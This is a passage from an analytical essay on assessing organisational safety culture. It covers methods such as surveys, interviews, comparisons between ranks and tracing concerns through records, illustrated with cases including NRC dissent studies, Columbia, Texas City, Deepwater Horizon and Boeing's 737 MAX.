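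When a survey over-samples experts, the assessor normally weights their answers back down to the experts' true share of the workforce. This gives a fair company average, but the experts' answers then affect it no more than they would have without over-sampling. Their results therefore have to be reported separately.

### Asking people who are known to have dissented

Another way to deal with the small number of dissenters is to survey only people who have already put an objection on record. The NRC's Office of Enforcement did this in 2013 and 2016, using anonymous, voluntary questionnaires for staff who had used the two dissent procedures. It included the results in its study of reprisal. Renee Pedersen, who had managed both procedures for many years, wrote the study shortly before she retired, and it circulated inside the agency in January 2018.

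Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, describes how the study became public. He requested it in February, and in June he received a copy in which the NRC had blacked out the dissenters' answers. By then, someone had leaked him an uncensored page covering users of the differing professional opinion programme.

The percentages on the leaked page may represent very few people. The 2013 figures were numbers like 11 and 22, which suggests nine respondents, from nine years of closed cases. Every figure for 2016 was either 0 or 100. All respondents that year reported a negative consequence, but there may have been only one. Utility Dive, a trade news site, reported that all the 2016 responses showed that employees felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. This was accurate, but readers were unlikely to guess how few employees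 might have responded.

The 2013 results for the other procedure, non-concurrence, came out at a Senate hearing in 2014. Besides the lowered appraisals and lost work already described, 25 per cent of respondents thought they had been passed over for promotion, and only 32 per cent said that their views had been fully considered before the decision, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Assuming ordinary rounding, a group of eight could have produced the figures on consequences, but producing those and the 32 per cent would take a single group of at least 56. So either the survey was larger than its critics supposed, or different numbers of people answered different questions. Publishing the counts with the percentages would have shown which.

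The NRC said it withheld the figures in 2018 because the group was small and some members' names were already public through their filings. Lochbaum called this bogus, since the page identified nobody. The agency had a point, because a unanimous result reveals every respondent's answer. But the redaction also hid how little evidence there was.

The study warned against using the answers of nine people to generalise about the agency, and equally against using them to dismiss what the dissenters had reported. It argued that the size of the group was not critical because the aim was to learn about individual experiences. That seems right up to a point, since one credible account is enough to show that a procedure can hurt the person who uses it, but not how often it does.

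Lochbaum went further and concluded that the NRC had a chilled work environment. He conceded that the leaked page could not prove this by itself, and also relied on private conversations with several dissenters and on the all-staff surveys. In 2015, for example, only 64 per cent of staff thought people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. The study found the data inconclusive. Part of the disagreement is about the definition of a chilled work environment, which requires only that several people perceive that the agency discourages concerns, and which almost any employer of 3,000 people would probably meet.

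A survey of formal dissenters has a selection problem that more respondents would not fix. According to the agency's public blog (NRC, 2014), an informal conversation is sufficient in the vast majority of cases. The survey therefore omits colleagues who got a good answer at the first attempt, which makes the agency look worse than it is. Omitting people who never spoke up has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which omission matters more.

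The number of dissents on file is not a useful measure either. Harrison (2018) pointed out in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, a review for the Office of Enforcement, that the number can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. More filings might mean that staff trust the procedure more, or that their managers have stopped listening.

Harrison tried to correct for one-sidedness by interviewing people in every role, including those who filed objections, members of the panels that reviewed the objections, and the managers who made the decisions. These interviews and the comments from earlier assessments produced more than 400 criticisms of the two procedures. The agency's tracking records confirmed the complaints about delay but contained nothing that could confirm or refute the others, such as those about independence or trust.

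The study of reprisal led to a recommendation to ask all employees whether they had experienced it. In its 2019 *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*, the NRC marked its own part as complete because it had proposed questions to the inspector general, but the survey that was to include them had been delayed until 2020. Former commissioners, senior leaders and staff were still discussing the dissent procedures at a June 2025 workshop, described in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025).

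### How much a few negative answers should count

Every large workforce includes some people unhappy for reasons unrelated to safety. Nuke Power Talk's *NRC and the Non-Concurrence Process* (2014), a blog post defending the procedure, argues for caution because unhappy people are the most likely to answer a survey about their treatment. Most NRC decisions involve specialists from several fields, whereas a dissenter often works alone and may fix on one solution and lose sight of the rest. On this view, it is unsurprising that the original decision usually stands, and a dissenter who loses may come to see every later slight as punishment. The post also accepts that a manager might unknowingly be harder on such a person in an appraisal.

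However, the number of people who hold a belief is poor evidence about a valve if most of the others have never seen the test records. The 1,195 colleagues who gave Mara's company an average of 4.2 had no opinion on the valve, so they were not disagreeing with her. Similarly, about half of NRC staff in 2015 said they didn't know whether using the dissent procedures would harm a career. One engineer with the data can be right when everybody else is content, as Roger Boisjoly and a few colleagues were, nearly alone, before the Challenger disaster.

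The figures support both arguments. Of the 41 people who chose 1, only 5, or 12 per cent, know of the hazard, so anyone who assumes that a low answer signals danger will usually be wrong. But a person who chose 1 is still about 30 times as likely to know of it as a respondent picked at random. Low answers are therefore a bad basis for concluding that there is a danger, but they are a very good way to choose whom to talk to next. One assessor could spend an hour with each of the 41 in about a week.

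The rest of the questionnaire can help distinguish general discontent from a specific concern about safety. Someone who is fed up with the company will probably also give low marks to pay, training and the canteen. Mara would rate those much as her colleagues do, and choose 1 only on questions about hazards. This method fails if she has already suffered for speaking up, since she may by then be angry about everything.

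Clustering is informative too. If 3 per cent of staff choose 1 for miscellaneous reasons, the chance that at least 4 of the 12 respondents in a particular team do so is about 1 in 3,000. Even among 100 teams, the chance of finding any such cluster is only about 3 per cent. One bad manager could still be the cause, so the assessor needs to find out what the four have in common. If people who rarely speak to each other independently name the same valve, a bad manager is no longer a plausible explanation.

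Investigators can check claims of punishment against personnel files. In 2010, the NRC's inspector general followed up complaints that non-concurrences had led to lower appraisals, and found several cases in which an employee's score fell in the next rating period, but could not show that the objection was the cause. A comparison with similar employees who had filed nothing would have made the evidence stronger. A few lower scores among the dissenters are strong evidence of punishment if almost nobody else's score fell, but weak evidence if one in five staff members gets a lower score in any given year.

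The best evidence for the concern itself is usually technical, so it matters whether the person can say what they saw, when, and what would prove them wrong. A worker who can only say that management doesn't care about safety may be right, but gives an assessor little to test. Mara can point to 3 late openings in 40 tests, and a few more tests on a hot day would show whether she is right. The assessor could then trace her concern through the company's records to find out who else had known.

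An assessor can decide which claims deserve that effort by using Harrison's review, which calls a differing view viable if, under the right conditions, it would substantially change a decision or the basis for it. The people interviewed largely agreed that the effort spent on a dissent should match the importance of the issue. An assessor should therefore ask what the company would do differently if the dissenter were right. A complaint about the format of inspection reports may change very little, but if Mara were right, the company would not fill the tank on Monday, so her answer is worth an interview even if the other 1,199 respondents chose 5.

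## Interviews, comparisons between ranks, and tracing concerns through records

The last premise behind the board's confidence is that concerns voiced to supervisors reach senior management. A staff survey is a poor test of this because workers rarely see what their supervisors pass on. Assessors can instead interview people at each level, compare the answers of different ranks, or trace a known concern through messages, meetings and reports. Only tracing shows directly what senior management received, but assessors must first know of a concern, and they often learn of it in an interview.

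### Choosing whom to interview

Managers who choose the interviewees can leave out awkward people, perhaps unintentionally. When the NRC assesses the culture of a plant with serious performance problems, it chooses the interviewees itself. Under its April 2025 inspection procedure, the NRC picks each focus group's members at random from one function, such as maintenance, and at least two assessors independently collect evidence from each function. It also invites anyone else who wants to talk to contact the team, which matters because random selection will usually miss a handful of dissenters.

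The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide for nuclear organisations that assess themselves starts from job titles instead. *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) recommends about 35 interviews, with people ranging from the plant manager to contractors, nurses and union representatives. It also suggests interviewing 5 to 10 per cent of the target population. The two figures agree only for an organisation of 350 to 700 people. By the percentage, Mara's company of 2,000 would need at least 100 interviews. Interviewers should not question friends, close colleagues or anyone in their own reporting line.

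To detect filtering, an assessor needs to interview people at every level of the same reporting line. Interviewing Mara, her supervisor and that supervisor's manager shows whether all three remember the same concern. If the assessor instead interviews Mara along with a supervisor from another department and a plant manager from another site, each may describe a reporting line that works well.

The IAEA suggests holding one focus group of leaders, one of front-line staff and one that combines them. It warns that people often censor themselves in front of those with more power, but regards this self-censorship as useful evidence about the organisation. In its illustrative case, Plant X, a senior manager opens the session by talking for several minutes, interrupts others and tells one participant that they are wrong. An assessor who watches this learns that people probably hold back concerns,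 but needs separate groups or private interviews to find out what those concerns are.

Even people of similar rank can silence one another. In another Plant X group, two operations staff do most of the talking until a maintenance worker answers a question about postponed work. The worker explains that for years staff have made urgent repairs with parts ordered for planned shutdowns, and says of head office, "They do not know the real state of the plant." Few questionnaires would have included a question about spare parts, so a survey could have missed this practice.

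Interviewers can promise confidentiality but not anonymity, because they know who they are talking to. The IAEA acknowledges this, yet elsewhere tells interviewers to assure people of anonymity. The NRC promises only that it will not attribute information to individuals "to the extent possible", which is more honest, though it reassures interviewees less. In a focus group, the other participants also know who said what, and the assessor cannot stop them from repeating it.

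### Asking about events

An assessor learns more by asking about a specific concern than by asking whether managers listen, which most people answer with a general impression. The assessor can ask staff, "When did you last tell your supervisor about something that worried you? What did the supervisor do with it, and how do you know?" The last part separates what the person saw from what they assume. The assessor can ask managers, "Which concern did you most recently decide not to pass on, and why?" Most managers will have a good reason, and the assessor can check it.

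A group's failure to answer can also be informative. When facilitators at Plant X ask how the plant handled an event, participants describe contractors who wore their safety equipment while building something at a manager's home. When the facilitators ask for another example, the participants fall silent for a while and then talk about a different plant.

The IAEA prefers unstructured interviews, in which the interviewee largely decides what to talk about. This makes it easier to discover a concern nobody thought to ask about, but harder to compare answers across ranks, because the supervisor and the plant manager may never mention the same subject. An assessor can start with open questions and then ask everyone in the reporting line about the same two or three events.

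Assessors then have to code the answers, that is, sort them into themes. The IAEA's procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Take notes as close to word for word as possible.
2. Have each assessor draft themes alone, then combine them.
3. Draw conclusions from each method separately.
4. Compare the conclusions from interviews, surveys, documents and observation, and look for contradictions.
5. Only then judge the results against a standard.

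The IAEA advises against turning interview findings into numbers. The NRC wants at least two methods used to assess each trait of safety culture. It calls an insight valid if several methods support it and reliable if several assessors reach it independently.

These rules guard against an assessor's prejudices, but they can also lead the assessor to discard minority dissent. If only Mara mentions the valve, her concern does not count as a theme. The NRC is most worried by findings that senior managers behave in ways that conflict with a safety culture, that one critical group is weak in several traits, or that most groups have weaknesses. Under the procedure, assessors are also not supposed to draw conclusions about culture from evidence that one manager is ineffective. That is reasonable when judging a whole plant, but a single manager can block a concern. An assessor looking for filtering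 therefore needs a separate list of specific allegations to follow up, however few people made them.

### What focus groups added at the FAA

In October 2019, after the two 737 Max crashes, the leaders of the FAA's aviation safety organisation asked MITRE, a research non-profit, to assess their organisation's culture. MITRE's draft report and survey results from February 2020 are in the House Transportation Committee's *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Records*. MITRE interviewed 17 executives and union leaders, sent a survey to all 7,147 staff, 25 per cent of whom replied, and then held 25 focus groups in six cities.

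The survey results became less favourable the further a question moved from the respondent's own desk:

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed |
|---|---|
| My front-line manager hears me when I raise a safety issue | 77% |
| Front-line managers address the issues that staff raise | 72% |
| I feel comfortable reporting a concern | 69% |
| Appropriate action follows when people report concerns | 49% |
| Employees get timely feedback on their concerns | 35% |

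The full table suggests that something went wrong above the front-line managers, although the top three rows alone would have pleased a board. The table doesn't show whether managers were blocking concerns, overruling them or just failing to explain their decisions.

Focus group participants were comfortable going to their immediate managers but reluctant to go higher. Some concerns reached senior leaders and then disappeared into what one participant called a "black hole". Technical staff described leaders who reversed their recommendations under pressure from industry, often without giving a reason. One participant said that when someone raised an issue up the chain, "it's not the safety argument being heard, it's the business argument". In the survey, 34 per cent of respondents picked fear of retribution as something that might stop people reporting. Focus group participants explained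 that formal punishment was rare and that people feared subtler consequences, such as an unwanted assignment, a lost promotion or a reputation as a complainer.

Some managers disagreed. They thought certain employees applied the rules too rigidly and did not understand how leaders reached their decisions. According to one comment, 10 to 20 per cent of safety complaints had "fire behind the smoke". Both sides could be right about different concerns, and more focus groups could not establish which side was right about each one.

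Staff at headquarters in Washington described senior leaders as strongly committed to safety, while staff in the field, especially in Seattle, often did not. An assessor who had interviewed only headquarters staff would have written a much more favourable report.

The groups averaged fewer than four people, with 93 participants in all. MITRE invited people at random, but attendance was voluntary, and according to one comment, some had stayed away because they were afraid to speak. MITRE did not report whether managers sat apart from their staff. In New York, five of the seven participants were managers.

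The FAA released the draft assessment on 7 August 2020, according to FlightGlobal. Two years later, the National Academies committee, whose task included advising the FAA on such assessments, had not seen it and relied on press reports. The FAA set up a confidential reporting system for these staff, which had received roughly 400 reports by January 2022.

### Comparing ranks

To compare ranks, an assessor puts the same questions to workers, supervisors, middle managers and executives, reports each group separately, and looks for the level at which the answers change. MITRE broke down every question in its survey this way. On two of the subjects, the answers change at different levels:

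| | Non-managers | Front-line managers | Middle managers | Senior managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,339 | 142 | 92 | 26 |
| Think fear of retribution may prevent reporting | 34% | 11% | 9% | 5% |
| Favourable view of how the organisation handles outside influence | 34% | 31% | 41% | 56% |

Staff and their immediate managers answer differently about fear, by far more than chance would explain. On outside influence, front-line managers are as critical as their staff, and only the managers above them are less critical. This may be because front-line managers know about the pressure and their superiors hear less of it. However, the 10-point difference between front-line and middle managers could be due to chance, and the 5 per cent of senior managers who mentioned fear was probably one person.

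If managers give more favourable answers than staff, that is a reason to look for filtering, but the gap has other possible explanations. Senior managers have less to fear and may answer from their own experience. Organisations may promote people who already think well of them. Managers may also know something that staff do not, such as that a second valve compensates when the first opens late. MITRE described less favourable answers from non-managers as typical of surveys, so some gap is normal even where concerns reach senior management unfiltered. Leaders who have heard every concern in full and disagree with them will also give more favourable answers than their staff.

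The comparison also seems to have left out some of the most fearful people. In MITRE's figures, about 30 per cent of people in the four groups combined mentioned fear of retribution, compared with 34 per cent of all respondents. Unless one of the published percentages is wrong, the difference comes from the 215 people who did not state their rank, more than half of whom must have mentioned fear.

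Factual questions work better than opinion questions for detecting filtering. Suppose an assessor asks everyone responsible for a storage tank, "Do you know of an unresolved problem with the relief valves?" Six of the 20 people in the tank team say yes, as do two of their three supervisors, but neither plant manager does. Optimism or a lack of fear among the managers would not easily explain that pattern. The assessor now knows to ask for the supervisors' weekly summaries. The method still depends on the assessor knowing to ask about the valves.

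### Tracing a concern

Tracing takes five steps:

1. Choose the concerns. Some should come at random from the company's log of reported problems and some from interviews, since a log omits anything that a supervisor never entered.
2. Record the original. The assessor writes down what the worker thought could happen, how likely it seemed, what the worker wanted done and when.
3. Collect every later version, including emails, slides, minutes and board papers, and ask the sender and the recipient of each, separately, what they understood.
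4. Compare each version with the original. The details to check are the severity, the uncertainty, the recommendation and whether the worker still objects.
5. Find where any change happened and ask the person responsible why.

The last step is necessary because a concern may have stopped before reaching senior management for a good reason, such as a broken test rig, and the records should confirm that reason.

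The NRC's procedure provides most of what assessors need to trace concerns through records. It requires "event follow-up studies" alongside interviews and observation, and gives assessors access to a year of senior management minutes and to summaries from the plant's system for recording and correcting problems. Assessors can then check whether a serious problem recorded in that system ever appears in the minutes. The IAEA warns that reading documents takes a lot of work, and that those written mainly to satisfy outsiders may not reflect what people really thought.

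Dissent may also be recorded in an unexpected part of a document. The FAA told congressional staff that its certification documents have no section for dissenting views, and that internal dissent appears on the grids where officials sign. In a November 2019 letter, two House committee chairs described one such case, in which FAA specialists thought that debris from a broken engine could cut the 737 Max's rudder cable. At least six refused to concur with a paper that let Boeing show compliance without a redesign, and a review panel later supported much of their case. The FAA certified the aircraft anyway in March 2017, and the responsible directorate upheld the paper that June. The House Transportation Committee records therefore suggest that the directorate overruled the objections, but they do not show whether the head of the FAA heard them.

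One documented loss proves that filtering happens, whereas a clean result proves much less. If an assessor traces 20 randomly chosen concerns and all of them arrive intact, the company could still be losing 14 per cent, because

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so a company with that loss rate would pass the test about one time in 20. Tracing also cannot find a concern that its holder never wrote down or mentioned.

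### The requests for images of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch 16 days earlier. NASA engineers had seen the strike on film and wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit to assess the damage. According to the investigation board's account, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, NASA engineers or managers made three requests for images, and there were at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage.

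The investigators had emails, meeting recordings and the recollections of almost everyone involved, so they could compare what people asked for with what the next person received.

| Who asked | Whom they asked | What became of the request |
|---|---|---|
| Bob Page, chair of the group that studied launch photographs | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center | Hale agreed and approached the Defense Department |
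| Bob White, a manager at a contractor | Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager at Johnson Space Center | Austin asked the Defense Department how one would request images, but did not request any |
| Rodney Rocha, co-leader of the team assessing the damage | Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering directorate | Shuttle managers took it for something engineers would like, not something the flight needed |

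Hale was a good person to ask because, according to NASA (2013), he had a Top Secret clearance and knew the procedure for requesting military images, which NASA had rarely used. But when Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, learned of the approach to the military, she asked other managers who needed the pictures. None of them pointed her to Rocha's team, so she found no formal requirement for them and stopped the effort.

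Ham knew that somebody wanted images, but not that the engineers assessing the damage thought they needed them. By the definitions used here, that is filtering rather than overruling. Misrouting was a large part of it, because Rocha had gone through the engineering hierarchy instead of the one running the flight. Ham might have refused even after hearing the engineers' case, because managers had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem. A survey could not have distinguished between these possibilities.

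The trace also turned up an email that Rocha wrote after hearing that there would be no images. He called the decision wrong and bordering on irresponsible, and pointed to NASA's posters that said, "If it's not safe, say so". He showed the email to a colleague but never sent it. Because he had raised his concern earlier, he could truthfully have told a survey that he reported safety concerns, even though he then stopped.

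Softening was visible on a single slide. Contractor engineers had estimated the damage with a model based on tests, and the slide's title suggested that the model tended to overestimate it. Text near the bottom gave the foam's volume as about 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches used in the tests. The managers running the flight heard a short oral summary and concluded from it that the strike did not endanger the shuttle.

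NASA briefed the Columbia Accident Investigation Board on its safety culture, but the board concluded in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) that the views in those briefings "did not reflect reality". Safety staff had often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence, even when they had tools for a fuller assessment.

No routine assessment will have the Columbia board's resources, which included a staff of more than 120 for almost seven months. The board also knew which concern to trace because the shuttle had been lost. But a small team could have traced just Rocha's request in a few days by reading his email, finding out whom Shack had asked, and asking Ham what she had heard.

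### Millstone: assessors who stayed

Most assessments look at a workplace once, but the independent overseers that the NRC ordered in October 1996 for the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut stayed for more than two years. The overseers, from Little Harbor Consultants, repeatedly interviewed staff, examined how the employee concerns programme handled its cases and reported their findings at public meetings. The plant's operator also ran its own staff surveys. To restart its reactors, it had to show that employees were willing to raise concerns, that line managers and the concerns programme dealt with them properly, and that executives could recognise and correct trouble spots.

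The overseers were there continuously, so they could watch managers respond to a real case. In August 1997, managers dismissed two contractors who had raised concerns about work on motor-operated valves. An investigation soon found the dismissals improper, and the company created a panel of executives to review serious disciplinary decisions before they took effect. The episode was better evidence than a manager's promise not to retaliate, because it showed that retaliation could still happen and that the company could now detect it.

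The NRC allowed one reactor to restart in mid-1998 and another in 1999, the year it also lifted the oversight order. As at Davis-Besse, staff who wanted the plant to reopen had a reason to give favourable answers. The overseers' case reviews were less vulnerable to this than the surveys, because the record of a badly handled concern stays in the file whatever employees say about it.

### Hanford: two reviews that disagreed

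The Energy Department is building a plant at Hanford in Washington State to turn radioactive waste from nuclear weapons production into glass. In July 2010, Walter Tamosaitis, a senior engineer with one of the contractors, wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that oversees safety at such sites. He said he had lost his place on the project for raising technical problems that could affect safety.

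The department's own safety office reviewed the project's culture that year. It found weaknesses but no widespread reluctance to raise concerns, and most of the people it interviewed said they were comfortable doing so. The safety board instead concentrated on how managers had treated technical dissent, interviewing 45 witnesses and examining more than 30,000 pages of documents. In June 2011 it concluded that managers at both the department and the contractor discouraged such dissent, especially if it threatened the schedule or budget, and sometimes rejected it without review. Staff believed that anyone who persisted could be taken off the project.

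The department accepted the board's recommendations but disputed its view of the overall culture, citing its own review. The two reviews largely addressed different questions. The department asked a broad group of staff about the general atmosphere, and most of them had probably never challenged an important decision. The board looked at what happened to people who had. Most staff can be comfortable in a workplace where a minority is suppressed, and the board's method was the better test for suppression. The department was also judging an organisation for which it was responsible.

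The department's next review, in January 2012, came much closer to the board's position. Its safety office, this time using outside specialists in safety culture, reported that staff in both the department and the contractor were reluctant to challenge management, and that some groups feared retaliation. A follow-up in 2014 found uneven progress. The department also looked beyond Hanford in 2013, when it and the contractors at its defence nuclear sites evaluated their own environments for raising concerns, according to EFCOG's *A Guide to Safety Culture Evaluation* (2015), published by a group of those contractors.

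In 2015, the parent company of Tamosaitis's employer settled his lawsuit for $4.1 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether his removal was retaliation. A company can also easily prevent tracing by withholding records. After the contractor dismissed Donna Busche, the project's nuclear safety manager, in February 2014, the department's inspector general tried to establish whether it had done so because she raised concerns. The inspector general could not reach a conclusion because the contractors withheld thousands of documents as legally privileged.

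## Assessments made before accidents, and what became of them

Managers can soften or block an assessor's findings, like any other concern, before they reach senior management. At three companies, assessors looked at safety culture, or one part of it, before a disaster. Assessors reported on BP's Texas City refinery two months before its 2005 explosion, visited the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig five weeks before it exploded in 2010, and surveyed Boeing staff almost two years before the first 737 MAX crash.

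An assessment made before an accident can fail because the assessors miss the problem, their finding never reaches senior management, or senior management receives it and does not act.

| | Texas City | Deepwater Horizon | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What assessors found | Fear of a catastrophe, cost pressure, poor equipment | Fear of reprisals, neglected maintenance | Pressure on staff who certify aircraft, fear of reporting it |
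| What they did not find | A tower that operators often overfilled | Bad cement, pumped a month later | Faults in flight-control software |
| Who received the findings | Site leaders, then two vice-presidents | Transocean, the rig's owner, but which executives is unclear | Certifying staff and programme leaders, but whether the chief executive did is unclear |
| Response before the accident | Praise, but no further intervention | None known | Revised training and reporting forms |

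### Texas City

Don Parus, who ran the refinery, had counted 22 deaths there in about 30 years and later found a 23rd. He testified that he had expected the number to cause alarm inside BP, but that it "didn't shock anybody" (*Ex-refinery boss says past death toll 'didn't shock' BP*, 2008). In late 2004, after another fatal accident, he hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, to establish what he called the "brutal facts".

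According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), Telos surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, including 69 supervisors. Telos's January 2005 report described an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The consultants had never seen such intense worry among the people closest to the equipment, who thought that managers cared too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture* reports that workers ranked making money first among management's priorities and people last.

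The site's leaders accepted these findings and quickly presented the main ones, in February, to BP's group vice-president for refining and his North American counterpart. The slides covered the condition of the refinery, budget cuts, production pressure and inadequate training. BP had ordered a 25 per cent budget cut for 2005, and Parus had won back less than half of it. The site now asked for another $41 million, but in the 2006 budget.

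On 20 February, the refinery's safety manager wrote that "we are on the verge of something bigger happening". On 15 March, the refinery's safety plan warned that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months. Eight days later, operators restarting a unit overfilled a tower, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

BP's executives had considered intervening further. According to the head of safety for refining, they held back because injury rates had improved. Those rates mostly reflect accidents to individual workers, such as falls, and are a poor measure of process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. BP measured and rewarded personal safety but gave process safety much less attention.

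The general warning appears to have been overruled rather than filtered, unless the slides left out how afraid the workers were. But information about the specific hazard was filtered, so an executive who took the Telos report seriously would still have had to find out that the tower was dangerous. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge. Operators did not report this, and managers did not check the computer records that showed it. Of eight earlier incidents involving the vent system through which the liquid escaped, three appeared in no BP database, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents.

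### Deepwater Horizon

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon and leased it to BP. After several serious accidents and near misses, Transocean hired Lloyd's Register, which inspects ships and rigs, to review its safety culture on four rigs and at its Houston headquarters. The law firm Parker Waichman reports that two inspectors visited the Deepwater Horizon from 12 to 16 March 2010 and spoke to at least 40 Transocean workers in focus groups and individual interviews.

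The New York Times obtained the confidential results and published them that July in *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (2010). Workers said they often saw unsafe behaviour, and some thought drilling took priority over planned maintenance. One said the rig had not been in dry dock in nine years, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists.

Energy Voice, citing the newspaper's figures, reports that 43 per cent of workers across the four rigs feared reprisals for reporting problems, as did about 54 per cent on the Deepwater Horizon. However, the presidential commission on the oil spill reported in 2011 that 46 per cent of the Deepwater Horizon's crew thought some colleagues feared reprisals. The two figures for that rig add up to 100, so one account may have reversed the answers. In a group of 40, the difference would be about three people.

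Other results were favourable. Transocean's summary described safety management on the rig as "relatively strong". Almost everyone felt able to raise concerns and expected action if the matter was "within the immediate control of the rig", according to Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010). That condition excludes decisions such as sending the rig to dry dock, which the crew could not make. As in the FAA's 2020 survey, respondents had high confidence in matters close to their own workplace, but this is little evidence of what happened to concerns that only people onshore could resolve.

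It isn't clear which executives had read the results by 20 April, when the rig exploded and killed 11 workers. But Transocean's managers already had a similar warning from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which had inspected four of the company's North Sea rigs in 2009 and described a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance". Time's *Quotes of the Day* (2010) dates this warning to two months before the explosion. SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs* reports that the inspectors also praised Transocean's training and the way it told staff about safety incidents.

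Even an immediate response to the survey might not have prevented the disaster. Contractors pumped the cement only the night before, and when it failed to seal the well, the crew misread a pressure test that should have revealed the failure. Lloyd's Register could not have discovered either problem in March, and protecting people who speak up doesn't help with a hazard nobody has recognised. Lloyd's Register did warn that crews might wrongly believe they knew about every hazard, and the presidential commission later quoted that warning.

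### Boeing's survey of its certifying staff

The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve designs on its behalf. They have to judge their employer's work as the regulator would, so Boeing must protect them from "undue pressure". Boeing's definition includes threats, too little time to do the job, and looking for a colleague who will approve what the first one would not.

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed these employees, and 523 had responded by the 28th. The slides are in a hearing record from the House Transportation Committee (2020).

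| Statement (shortened) | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I understand how to report undue pressure | 97% |
| I am comfortable raising it with my management | 90% |
| I am confident the process will deal with it effectively | 82% |
| I encounter situations where I perceive potential undue pressure | 39% |
| I am concerned about the consequences of reporting it | 29% |
| I have experienced it from beyond my direct reporting structure | 24% |

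If everyone answered every question, at least 19 per cent of respondents, or about 100 people, were both comfortable telling their managers about pressure and worried about the consequences of reporting it. The written comments suggest this was because direct managers tended to understand the problem, while the pressure often came from more senior management. Boeing offered no neutral answer, which some respondents would have preferred, so some percentages may include undecided people.

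The FAA also interviewed about 50 of these employees between August 2016 and January 2017. Undue pressure was a main topic. According to Boeing's slides, the FAA found no unaddressed cases of it and made no formal findings. If the interviewees resembled the survey respondents, about 20 of them had perceived pressure and about 15 feared the consequences of reporting it. They may have kept this from the FAA, or the FAA may have been satisfied that someone had dealt with each case.

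Boeing responded by planning a clearer definition of undue pressure, a revised training course, a new reporting tool and a stronger procedure for escalating cases. Much of this treated the problem as confusion over roles, since many of these employees both developed proposals for Boeing and approved them for the FAA. The pressure seems to have continued. In 2020, the FAA proposed $1.25 million in penalties over Boeing's treatment of certifying staff at its South Carolina plant during a period that began a year after the survey (Werfelman, 2020).

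Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee found that the programme's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He also did not know that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic.

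The 2016 survey could not have revealed this because its questions covered pressure, not what each level knew. Tracing the test pilot's result from the simulator to the chief project engineer would have been a much better test. It might also have shown how Boeing handled a question from one of its certifying engineers about repeated activation. Engineers and pilots discussed the question and judged repeated activation no worse than a single activation.

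### What later reviewers found

BP set up a panel at the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's urging to review safety culture and oversight at its five US refineries. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, led it. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that three refineries, including Texas City, lacked an open and trusting environment, while the other two did better. Its consultants reported that thinning pipes had been neglected and equipment tests were overdue, according to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries* (2007).

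Telos had already reported much of what the panel found at Texas City. The panel's main addition was to show that other BP sites had the same weaknesses. It could therefore direct its recommendations at BP's executives, and it told them to provide effective leadership on process safety.

After the MAX crashes, Congress required an expert panel to review Boeing. From March 2023 to February 2024, the panel reviewed seven surveys and more than 4,000 pages of company documents, and interviewed over 250 people. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* describes a "disconnect" between senior management and other staff on safety culture. Boeing had moved its certifying staff further from the managers whose work they judged, but the panel thought retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and furloughs.

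About seven years after Boeing's own survey, fear of consequences was still a problem. Interviewees doubted that the reporting systems would protect them, and the panel was also concerned about missing or late feedback, according to The Air Current. The FAA was poorly placed to check. A 2024 government audit found that it had not enforced its requirement that Boeing give enough detail when reporting allegations of undue pressure (AIN, 2024). In September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

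The panel was ten months into its work when a door plug, which fills the opening for an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024. In its 2025 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board said that factory workers had removed the plug for repairs and that nobody had refitted its four bolts. It blamed Boeing for failing to adequately train, guide and oversee workers in removing parts and recording the removals. It also faulted the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct repeated lapses in that process.

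The two reviews complement each other. The expert panel studied whether people could raise concerns safely, but there may have been no concern about this plug to raise. There was no record of its removal, so nothing prompted later inspectors to check the bolts. The wider pattern of earlier lapses, however, had left evidence that Boeing and the FAA could have acted on.

### How findings get filtered

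On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, Parus summarised the Telos results for all the supervisors at Texas City. He accepted that the evidence was "strong and clear". But he also said that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever" and that the refinery had made a record profit of over $1 billion. A supervisor could reasonably have concluded that the site was already recovering.

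Selecting a different number has a similar effect. When members of Congress asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in 2019 about the 39 per cent who perceived undue pressure, he emphasised the 97 per cent who understood how to report it. Both figures were accurate, but knowing how to report pressure doesn't make it safe to report.

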